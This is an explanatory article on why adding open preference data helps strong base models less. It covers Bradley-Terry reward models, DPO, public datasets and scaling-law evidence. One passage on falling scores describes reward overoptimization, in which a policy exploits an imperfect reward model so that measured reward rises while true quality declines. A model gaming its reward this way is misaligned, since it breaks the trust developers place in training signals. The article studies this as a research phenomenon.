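# Diminishing Returns from Open Preference Data as Base Models Improve

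## What preference data is and what it means for more of it to stop helping

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model acting as judge preferred. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate given responses. Preference training comes next and trains the model to give the kind of answer that judges prefer. The base model is the model just before preference training, whether or not it has had SFT. The policy is the model that writes the responses and that developers want to improve.

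Anyone can download several hundred thousand comparisons of this kind, but teams that start from a strong base model often find that adding more of them changes little. That result can mean several things, which call for different remedies, so it helps to be exact about what a comparison contains and how a model learns from it.

### The preference pair

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). In a simple example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen response begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The rejected one begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule at the first word. Nobody had to judge the two poems,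 because Lambert got the rejected one by leaving the rule out of the request and then paired both poems with the full prompt.

Most pairs do need a judge, and the judge only compares the two responses. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is often not a correct answer, just a better one than the alternative. A model can still learn from the comparison when both responses are wrong.

### Training a reward model

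One use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the usual build: a base model plus one linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a single number. Training adjusts the model until those numbers agree with the labels. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

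P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference is 1, the predicted probability that the chosen poem wins is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With a difference of 3, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. If the model instead gave the first poem a 1 and the second a 2, the loss would be 1.31.

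Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. In training, each pair pushes on the scores with a strength proportional to one minus the predicted probability. This is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order, 0.27 for the pair with a difference of 1, and 0.05 for the pair with a difference of 3. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore changes the model very little, and even a very large dataset can consist mostly of such pairs.

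A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so this method can only find good answers the policy could already write. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to train the policy. The objective is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually measured by KL divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a single reward model for both purposes and improved an open chat model each way.

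### Training the policy directly

The other use skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

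loss = −log sigmoid( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets how strongly the training resists drift from the starting model. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the chosen response grows relative to the ratio for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs in the wrong order, where the rejected response has the higher ratio, get the most weight in the update, as wrongly ordered pairs do when training a reward model.

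With β at 0.1, a loss of 0.31 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), this is about 5% per token. Because the loss depends only on the change in these odds, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Every pair also starts at the same loss, 0.69, even if the base model already strongly favours the chosen response, because the policy and the starting model are identical at the outset. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has learned to do anything it could not do before.

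### The open datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the general-purpose public datasets into generations. The earliest includes HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its prompts are simple, and its responses come from models that are weak by later standards. UltraFeedback replaced the human judges with GPT-4. Nvidia's HelpSteer series returned to human judges and checked their work more strictly, beginning with a first release that *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) improved on. The mixes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, again use a model as judge.

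Two of the public sets take their labels from ordinary web users. Stanford's SHP treats a Reddit comment as chosen if it has a higher vote score than an earlier comment on the same post, because it reached that score despite having had less time in view. LMArena (2025) released votes from its public site, where users see answers from two models and pick one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives the exact extent of that release.

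| Dataset | Year | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | about 162,000 comparisons | mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| SHP | 2023 | 385,563 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit users, through votes | Stanford |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 340,025 pairs on 63,967 prompts | 17 models | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
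| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 prompts with two rated responses; 7,118 usable preference pairs | mostly Nvidia's Nemotron models | about 1,000 paid annotators | Wang and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 mixes | 2024 | 271,409 pairs (8B model); 334,302 (70B model) | a pool of open and proprietary models, and Tülu 3's own SFT model | GPT-4o | *Tulu 3* |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 samples | 17 models | over 6,400 paid annotators | Wang and colleagues |
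| Arena 140K | 2025 | about 136,000 votes | 53 models | users of the site | *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* |

The sizes are not directly comparable. Arena voters can also answer "tie" or "both bad", so that set holds fewer usable pairs than votes. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which make six possible pairs, so its large count comes from much less text. Size is also a poor guide to value. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the right response, Wang and colleagues got 88.8% from a Llama 3 70B base model with HelpSteer2 and 73.9% from the same base model with the far larger HH-RLHF. They attribute part of the gap to training on detailed ratings instead of simple choices between responses, so data quality does not explain all of it.

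The age of the data also matters. Apart from Arena 140K, every set in the table with machine-written responses uses models from 2024 or earlier. Newer collections exist, such as *compar:IA* (2026), a French government project that had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French.

Most of the preference data that leading developers use is not public. Meta disclosed that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons, but little else about them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and collecting such data from scratch is expensive. So when adding more open data stops helping, that is evidence about these particular datasets, but it is little evidence about how much new comparisons would help if current models wrote the responses and specialists judged them.

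### Marginal gain

The quantity at issue is the marginal gain, which is the change in a test score from adding a stated amount of data while the base model, the training recipe and the test stay fixed. If any of those three also changes, the change in score no longer measures the effect of the data alone.

The marginal gain from more preference data depends on which pairs are added, which a curve of score against number of pairs does not show. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a clean example of this. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues selected pairs from five open datasets and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT, on mixtures of increasing size. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.16 with 170,000 pairs to 55.36 with 187,000 and 56.04 with 190,000. The first increase added about 0.07 points per thousand pairs and the second about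 0.23, or about three times as much. The first batch was extra mathematics and code, while the second was information-seeking and reasoning prompts that the mixture had been short of.

A gain also has to be larger than the variation between training runs. *Tulu 3* repeated its SFT stage, changing only the random seed. Average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of the 8B model, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of the 70B model. Although these runs come from a different stage of training, they suggest that a gain of 0.7 points from a single run of a large model may be noise.

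### Four things that go by the name of diminishing returns

Slow but steady growth is the mildest of them. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data brought about the same improvement. For policies, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a gain that grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, as long as the policy is allowed to drift far enough from its starting point to use them. If that formula holds exactly, the gain from 100,000 comparisons is 12% larger than the gain from 10,000. Adding 10% more data to the 100,000 would increase the gain by only about 0.4%, which is too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect, so a team would report a plateau even though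 the gain was still growing.

A true plateau, or saturation, means that more pairs of the kind already in use bring no measurable gain, although the skill could still improve. The *Tulu 3* team enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same responses to the same prompts, and the average score after DPO hardly moved. When the team added pairs with new prompts instead, scores on several benchmarks rose, so the model could still improve after the recycled prompts were saturated. The training recipe can also cause a plateau. In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, a tight limit on drift caps the gain, and beyond that point extra comparisons don't help until someone loosens the limit.

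Whether a plateau appears depends on the test. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three older open datasets. The added data raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on test sets from those three sources, but by only 0.1 points on a fourth, unrelated test set. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a similar split at larger scale. With more data, reward models kept getting better at spotting deceptive features in responses, but their results on tests of subjective preference showed no trend.

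Sometimes new data appears to stop helping because scores on the test are already near the maximum. By 2025 the best reward models had passed 95% on RewardBench, so a new dataset could add less than five points to their scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) then built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Part of that drop comes from the format, because models must pick the best of four responses on most of the new test, instead of the better of two. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would rank the best response above all three others only about 86% of the time, if its errors were independent. Even so, the harder test can show differences between models that the old one could not.

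The last case is a falling score. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on code pairs only. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 57.93 to 70.68, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 54.95 to 45.05. The average over all 14 benchmarks barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16, so anyone reading only the average would have seen a plateau. Scores can also fall when training goes on too long against an imperfect reward model. The policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and true quality declines while the measured reward keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern in direct methods such as DPO. More data does not cause this decline, and better data can postpone it.

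### Reward models and policies can give different answers

A reward model is tested on how well it ranks existing responses, whereas a policy has to write them. More preference pairs can improve the ranking without changing what the policy produces, and DPO can change the policy with no separate reward model to evaluate. In one project, Bai and colleagues found that their reward models kept improving with more data, but they expected diminishing returns from further reinforcement learning once a policy's responses already scored highly.

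A better reward model also doesn't reliably make a better policy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on *RewardBench 2* closely tracked results in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy's results could drop significantly if the reward model came from a different model family, even if the reward model had scored high. A gain in reward-model accuracy from extra pairs may therefore improve results in best-of-N sampling but not in reinforcement learning, even with the same pairs and reward model.

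## How the gain shrinks as preference pairs are added

Returns from preference data diminish even when the base model stays the same. Researchers have measured this most carefully for reward models, because they can train them on datasets of many sizes and test each one on held-out pairs. There is less evidence for policies, and most of it concerns which pairs a team adds rather than how many.

### A logarithmic curve for reward-model accuracy

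Bai and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracy of their reward models on the helpfulness part of their data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The formula gives 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. It is based on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. After ordinary pretraining, each was also trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the formula describes what human comparisons add to a model already trained on many comparisons of another kind.

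The formula gives no base for its logarithm, and the base matters a lot. A conversion between two rating scales in the same appendix is fairly strong evidence that the logarithm is natural. There, Bai and colleagues give (log 10)/400 as about 1/174, which is correct for the natural logarithm (2.303/400 = 1/173.7), whereas base 10 would give 1/400. With natural logarithms, doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.693 = 0.0104, or about one percentage point, and gaining five points takes e^(0.05/0.015), or about 28 times as much data. In base 10, a doubling would add less than half a point, and five points would take more than 2,000 times as much data.

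*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, supports the natural-log reading. The project trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points. The two projects had different tasks, labellers and models, so the agreement may be partly luck. Their results for model size differ. Doubling the parameters added about 1.8 points in the summarization project, but adds only 0.5 points in the formula from Bai and colleagues.

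For a reward model with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives 68.4% accuracy at 10,000 preference pairs and 71.5% at 80,000. Adding another thousand pairs would raise accuracy by 0.14 points at 10,000 pairs and 0.02 points at 80,000. On a test set of 5,000 pairs, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 0.6 points, so a team that adds a thousand pairs at a time will not be able to distinguish either gain from noise. The team would need to double its data several times to detect the rise.

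Bai and colleagues' formula has no term that combines P and D, so doubling the data adds the same one point to the smallest model and the largest. Because this equal gain follows from the form of the equation, it is not evidence about whether a stronger base model gains less from more pairs. Testing that requires experiments that vary both the base model and the number of pairs.

The slope also varies from one dataset to another. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summarization comparisons, the pattern did not hold, and behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest that this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four open datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They found the largest average gain per doubling for PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety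 comparisons, where accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by between 2.4% and 4.7%, depending on the model. On RewardBench, adding data did not improve results for most datasets on most tasks, and 10,000 pairs were often enough.

Smaller gains can also continue for a long time. Meta retrained its reward models on a growing set of comparisons as new batches arrived each week, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that accuracy had still not levelled off after more than a million comparisons.

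### Picking the best of many responses

Developers want accuracy on held-out pairs only as a way to get better responses. Aouad and colleagues ask how much M comparisons can improve those responses. They treat the problem as picking the best item from a large random collection, which inherently has diminishing returns.

Suppose someone draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps the largest. On average, the largest is 1.54 with 10 draws, 2.51 with 100, 3.24 with 1,000, and 3.85 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before, first 0.97, then 0.73, then 0.61. For large n, the average maximum of n draws grows like √(2 log n).

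In the model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The starting policy picks a suitable response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. A dataset of M comparisons then shows, for M pairs of responses, which one has the higher reward. Someone chose those pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. The trained policy sees the prompt and the labels, and may drift from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most K. Its gain, Δ, is its average reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

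Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has two halves, one for the limit on drift and one for the limit on data.

**The limit on drift.** Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is just a random draw from the Gaussian. A standard inequality from information theory restricts how far the average of any quantity f can move when a new distribution replaces an old one:

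average of f under the new ≤ KL divergence + log( average of e^f under the old )

Let f be t · (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side is then t · Δ. On the right, the KL divergence is at most K, and for a Gaussian the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

**The limit on data.** M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of every other response is still μ. The policy can gain only by choosing a response that appears in the comparisons and also suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even with perfect knowledge of their rewards, it could do no better than pick the best one. Let Z be the amount by which that best reward exceeds μ, or zero if none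 does. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so choosing the best t in the same way gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so Δ is at most the smaller of the two.

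An upper bound alone leaves open the possibility that real gains are far smaller, or that they stop growing altogether. Aouad and colleagues rule this out within their model by building a dataset that gets close. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every one of them with every other, which uses no more than M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of at most e^K suitable responses from the ranked set and picks the highest. Choosing one response out of a group of s costs at most log s in KL divergence, so the policy stays within its limit. For large K and M, its gain approaches at least

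σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

The square root inside the logarithm only halves log M, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when data limits the gain. The same rate holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it won, and the errors average out as the set grows. The lower bound shows that a well-chosen set of M comparisons can achieve this gain, but it doesn't guarantee the gain for every dataset of that size.

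The bounds also indicate that the optimization limit K should grow in step with log M, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the standard formula gives K as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about log N − 1 when N is large. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify sampling about ten times as many responses.

### Testing the square-root-log law

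Testing such a law with human judges would be very expensive, because it takes both a large training set and a reliable measure of true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs labeled by the gold model, then used the gold model to score the responses that the proxies selected. More comparisons led to better gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, adding more made little difference, and the proxies did little better than chance.

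Aouad and colleagues repeated this design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the labels. The proxies started from pretrained-only Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from Arena 140K, and an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each, which were split into 300 pairs. Aouad and colleagues then increased M from 600 to 300,000 by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000.

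They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For many values of N, they selected the response with the highest proxy score out of N, and they recorded the highest average gold reward this reached. They also tried reweighting, in which each sampled response gets a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. They made the noisy labels by drawing each one at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

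Finally, they fitted the curve a + b · f(M) to ten data sizes, using four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for seven of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
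| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The other three settings all used exact labels. There, √(log M) reached 0.989 in both settings with the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 in the one with the 4B proxy and best-of-N.

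The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. Log M fits slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels and almost as well everywhere else. The difference between the two is not statistically significant for the 0.6B proxy in any setting, but tests favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

The choice between log M and √(log M) hardly matters in practice. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million brings the same gain as going from 30,000 to 300,000 under log M, and about 9% less under √(log M).

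Doubling M from 600 to 1,200 pairs raises √(log M) from 2.529 to 2.663, a gain of about 0.134b, where b is the fitted slope. Doubling it from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √(log M) from 3.551 to 3.648, a gain of about 0.096b. The second doubling brings 28% less improvement and takes 500 times as many new pairs, so each new pair adds about one seven-hundredth as much. On the same curve, the first 10,000 or so pairs bring half of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000, and the last 150,000 bring less than a tenth.

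Some of the early rise may come from longer training. Each update used 600 comparisons and each model made one pass over its data, so training took one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. When Gao and colleagues checked for this problem in their own experiments, four passes over the same pairs gave the same gold score as one, while one pass over four times as many pairs gave a substantially higher one. This suggests that the gains came from new data rather than extra updates, although their models were older and mostly smaller.

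The fit is also better than the theory's assumptions would suggest. In the theory, the policy picks from responses that appear in the comparisons. In the experiment, the proxies score new responses to new prompts, so the results depend on how well the proxies generalize, which the theory represents only through the number p. The gold rewards were not quite Gaussian either. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. A short upper tail should make returns diminish faster than the model implies, so the curve may flatten further with more data than they tested.

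The results also have more basic limits. A model supplied all the labels, and real judges disagree in ways that a Bradley-Terry formula does not capture. The largest proxy had only 4 billion parameters. The experiments also used reweighting instead of training a policy, and reinforcement learning can fall short of the ideal that reweighting approximates.

The nearest evidence from actual policy training comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). Hou and colleagues trained GLM4-9B, after SFT, by reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but results on mathematics and coding benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. This does not test the law in M, because the comparisons used to train the reward model did not change during the run. The plateau is what one would expect once a policy has learned all it can from a fixed reward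 model, though Hou and colleagues think the training method could also explain it.

### Why the number of pairs overstates the information

In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the number of prompts grew along with the number of pairs. Many open datasets grow by forming more pairs from prompts and responses they already contain, which takes less work. In 2024, the Tülu 3 team tested both kinds of growth by applying DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT.

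Adding pairs with new prompts helped, while adding pairs on UltraFeedback's existing prompts hardly changed the average score and slightly lowered scores on reading comprehension (DROP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval). The two experiments used different data, so the new prompts may not explain the whole difference. In a closer comparison, the team tested 100,000 prompts already used in SFT against unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, although the best final mix contained both.

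The gain shrinks because the extra pairs add no judgments beyond GPT-4's existing ratings of the four responses to each prompt. The enlarged dataset had 383,000 pairs, almost exactly six for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, which is every pair that four responses can make. If the first response is better than the second and the second is better than the third, the pair of first and third only repeats what the other two pairs imply.

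Counting the possible rankings gives a rough measure of the overlap. Four responses form six pairs but have only 24 possible rankings, and identifying the right one takes about 4.6 yes-or-no answers. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but identifying their ranking takes only about 18.5 answers. The dataset that Aouad and colleagues construct for their lower bound is an extreme case. With M at 300,000, it compares every pair among 774 responses, but identifying the complete ranking takes only about 6,300 answers, or 2% of the number of labels. Noisy labels change this arithmetic, because repeated comparisons then help average out mistakes.

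Overlapping pairs can also harm a reward model. For InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the team shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the model overfit. Each response appeared in up to eight separate updates, so the model trained on the same text several times in one pass. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved this and improved accuracy on held-out data. The dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which would yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs depending only on how many responses the labellers ranked per prompt.

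New responses to old prompts are a milder case, because they bring new text and new judgments. Hou and colleagues tested them on reward models for mathematics, with 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. The labels marked each solution right or wrong, so this was not strictly pair data. They enlarged the dataset either by adding solutions to every question or by adding questions with 40 solutions each. Both helped, but at equal dataset size, more questions always gave better results in best-of-N sampling. For example, all 11,000 questions with five solutions each beat an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each, with 55,000 solutions in both sets.

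A very small DPO experiment also suggests that the gain shrinks as pairs are added. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to write sonnets. With 65 pairs on unseen prompts, DPO improved on SFT by 0.28 points on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference text. With 325 pairs on 65 prompts, the best version was the one before DPO began. Differences this small could easily be noise.

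Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general account of when extra pairs help a reward model. They define the connectivity of a dataset by considering any two scoring functions that a model could learn. If two such functions can agree on almost every training comparison and still score the test responses very differently, connectivity is low, because the data cannot tell them apart. Their bound on the error in score differences has the form

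error ≤ (1 / connectivity) × (a term that shrinks as the number of pairs n grows)

Part of that last term shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving that part takes four times as many pairs. Adding more comparisons of the same kind increases n but doesn't change connectivity. The bound also assumes that the pairs are drawn independently. Pairs from a single ranking are not independent, so n overstates how much independent data they provide.

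Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four open datasets, using the internal representations of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 74.0% with HH-RLHF, 74.8% with PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% with SHP and 82.2% with UltraFeedback itself. Even without UltraFeedback's advantage of matching the test, SHP beat HH-RLHF by more than four points with the same number of pairs. SHP's connectivity to the test set was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. By the formula from Bai and colleagues, gaining four points just by adding pairs would take about 14 times as much data.

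Even independent, well-connected pairs cannot remove every error. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can represent certain patterns of preference, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when a set of scores could reproduce the preferences exactly, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when none could, even though the model was settling on the best scores available. More pairs of any kind would not remove most of that remaining error, and reducing it would take a different kind of reward model.

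## How the gain changes when the base model is stronger

A stronger base model usually makes a better reward model from the same preference pairs, but that alone does not show that extra pairs help it less. It could start higher and still gain as much from each doubling of the data as a weaker model does. The claim that open preference data does little for strong models requires them to gain less from each doubling, and testing this takes at least two base models, each trained on at least two amounts of data.

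### Why a strong reward model learns less from an easy pair

The training formula gives a good reason to expect a flatter curve. Training changes a reward model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For one pair, differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss gives

gradient of loss = −sigmoid( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) × ( gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected) )

The last bracket gives the direction that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in front weights the pair by one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. This weight is 0.05 when the model ranks the pair correctly with 95% confidence, and 0.5 when it gives each response a 50% chance.

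Suppose a weak model is undecided on all 10,000 pairs in a dataset, so its weights add up to 5,000. A stronger model ranks 8,000 of the pairs correctly with 95% confidence and is undecided on the other 2,000. Its weights add up to 1,400, the same total as for a dataset of only 2,800 undecided pairs. This comparison is rough because it ignores the directions of the updates.

Learning can also stop while the weights are still large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and the model predicts q. Each label for A pushes the score difference up with weight 1 − q, and each label for B pushes it down with weight q. The average push is

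p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

The gain from new preference labels is zero when the model's prediction matches the real split of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A and the model already predicts 60%, every new label still moves the model, but the movements cancel out.

Pretraining could supply much of this knowledge. A model that predicts web text well probably represents whether an answer addresses the question, is coherent and is polite, and general preference data teaches many of the same distinctions. However, a new reward model cannot use these representations immediately, because its scoring layer starts untrained. Aouad and colleagues, for example, filled that layer with random numbers close to zero. The initial scores carry no information, so nearly every pair has a weight of about 0.5, however strong the base model is. The easy pairs lose their weight only after the layer has learned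 from the first pairs which direction in the representation separates good responses from bad ones. A reward model built on a strong base model should therefore still improve steeply at first, but level off sooner.

Training curves are consistent with this. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge model that compares responses using written criteria. Its accuracy rose markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The written criteria also make the task easier, so pretraining may be only part of the explanation. In *WorldPM*, reward models very early reached 82% accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was the longer one, but only 57% where it was the shorter. Accuracy then stayed about level on the longer-chosen pairs and kept rising with the logarithm of the data on the shorter-chosen pairs. Once a model has learned to prefer longer responses, most of the remaining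 gradient comes from pairs where the shorter response was chosen.

The argument does not apply to DPO, because every pair starts with the same loss and a weight of exactly 0.5, whatever the base model already prefers. DPO can therefore use many updates to exaggerate preferences that a strong policy already had.

### What scaling laws for transfer predict

Researchers have fitted formulas for how far pretraining can replace fine-tuning data, though for predicting text rather than for ranking responses. In the best-known example, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, some had already trained on ordinary text, and some had trained on an equal mix of text and code in other languages. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would need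 to match it from scratch. They call this the effective data transferred, and it follows

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, text pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much Python.

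When fine-tuning data is scarce, D_T makes up nearly all of the effective data, so doubling D_F multiplies the total by 2^0.18, an increase of 13%. For models that had also been trained on other programming languages, α falls to 0.096, and doubling D_F adds only 7%. For a model trained from scratch, doubling the Python data doubles the effective data.

Model size, N, cancels out of this calculation. A larger model has more effective data, but while transferred data dominates, doubling D_F raises effective data by the same 13% at every model size. Pretraining on material closer to the task lowers this percentage. By analogy, a base model should gain less from extra preference pairs mainly when its earlier training resembled those pairs, and size alone should matter less.

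Two later papers bear more directly on whether the curve flattens. Let X stand for the strength of the base model, measured by its size or its pretraining data, and D for the amount of fine-tuning data. An additive law has separate terms for the two:

loss = A/X^α + B/D^β + E

Under this law, doubling D reduces the loss by the same amount for every base model. The fit that Bai and colleagues made for reward-model accuracy also has separate terms, so it builds in the same assumption. A multiplicative law combines them:

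loss = A/(X^α · D^β) + E

Under a multiplicative scaling law, the benefit of doubling the finetuning data shrinks as model size or pretraining data grows. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) compares this law with an additive one on translation and summarization, where the multiplicative law generalizes better. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) fits a multiplicative law to a second round of pretraining.

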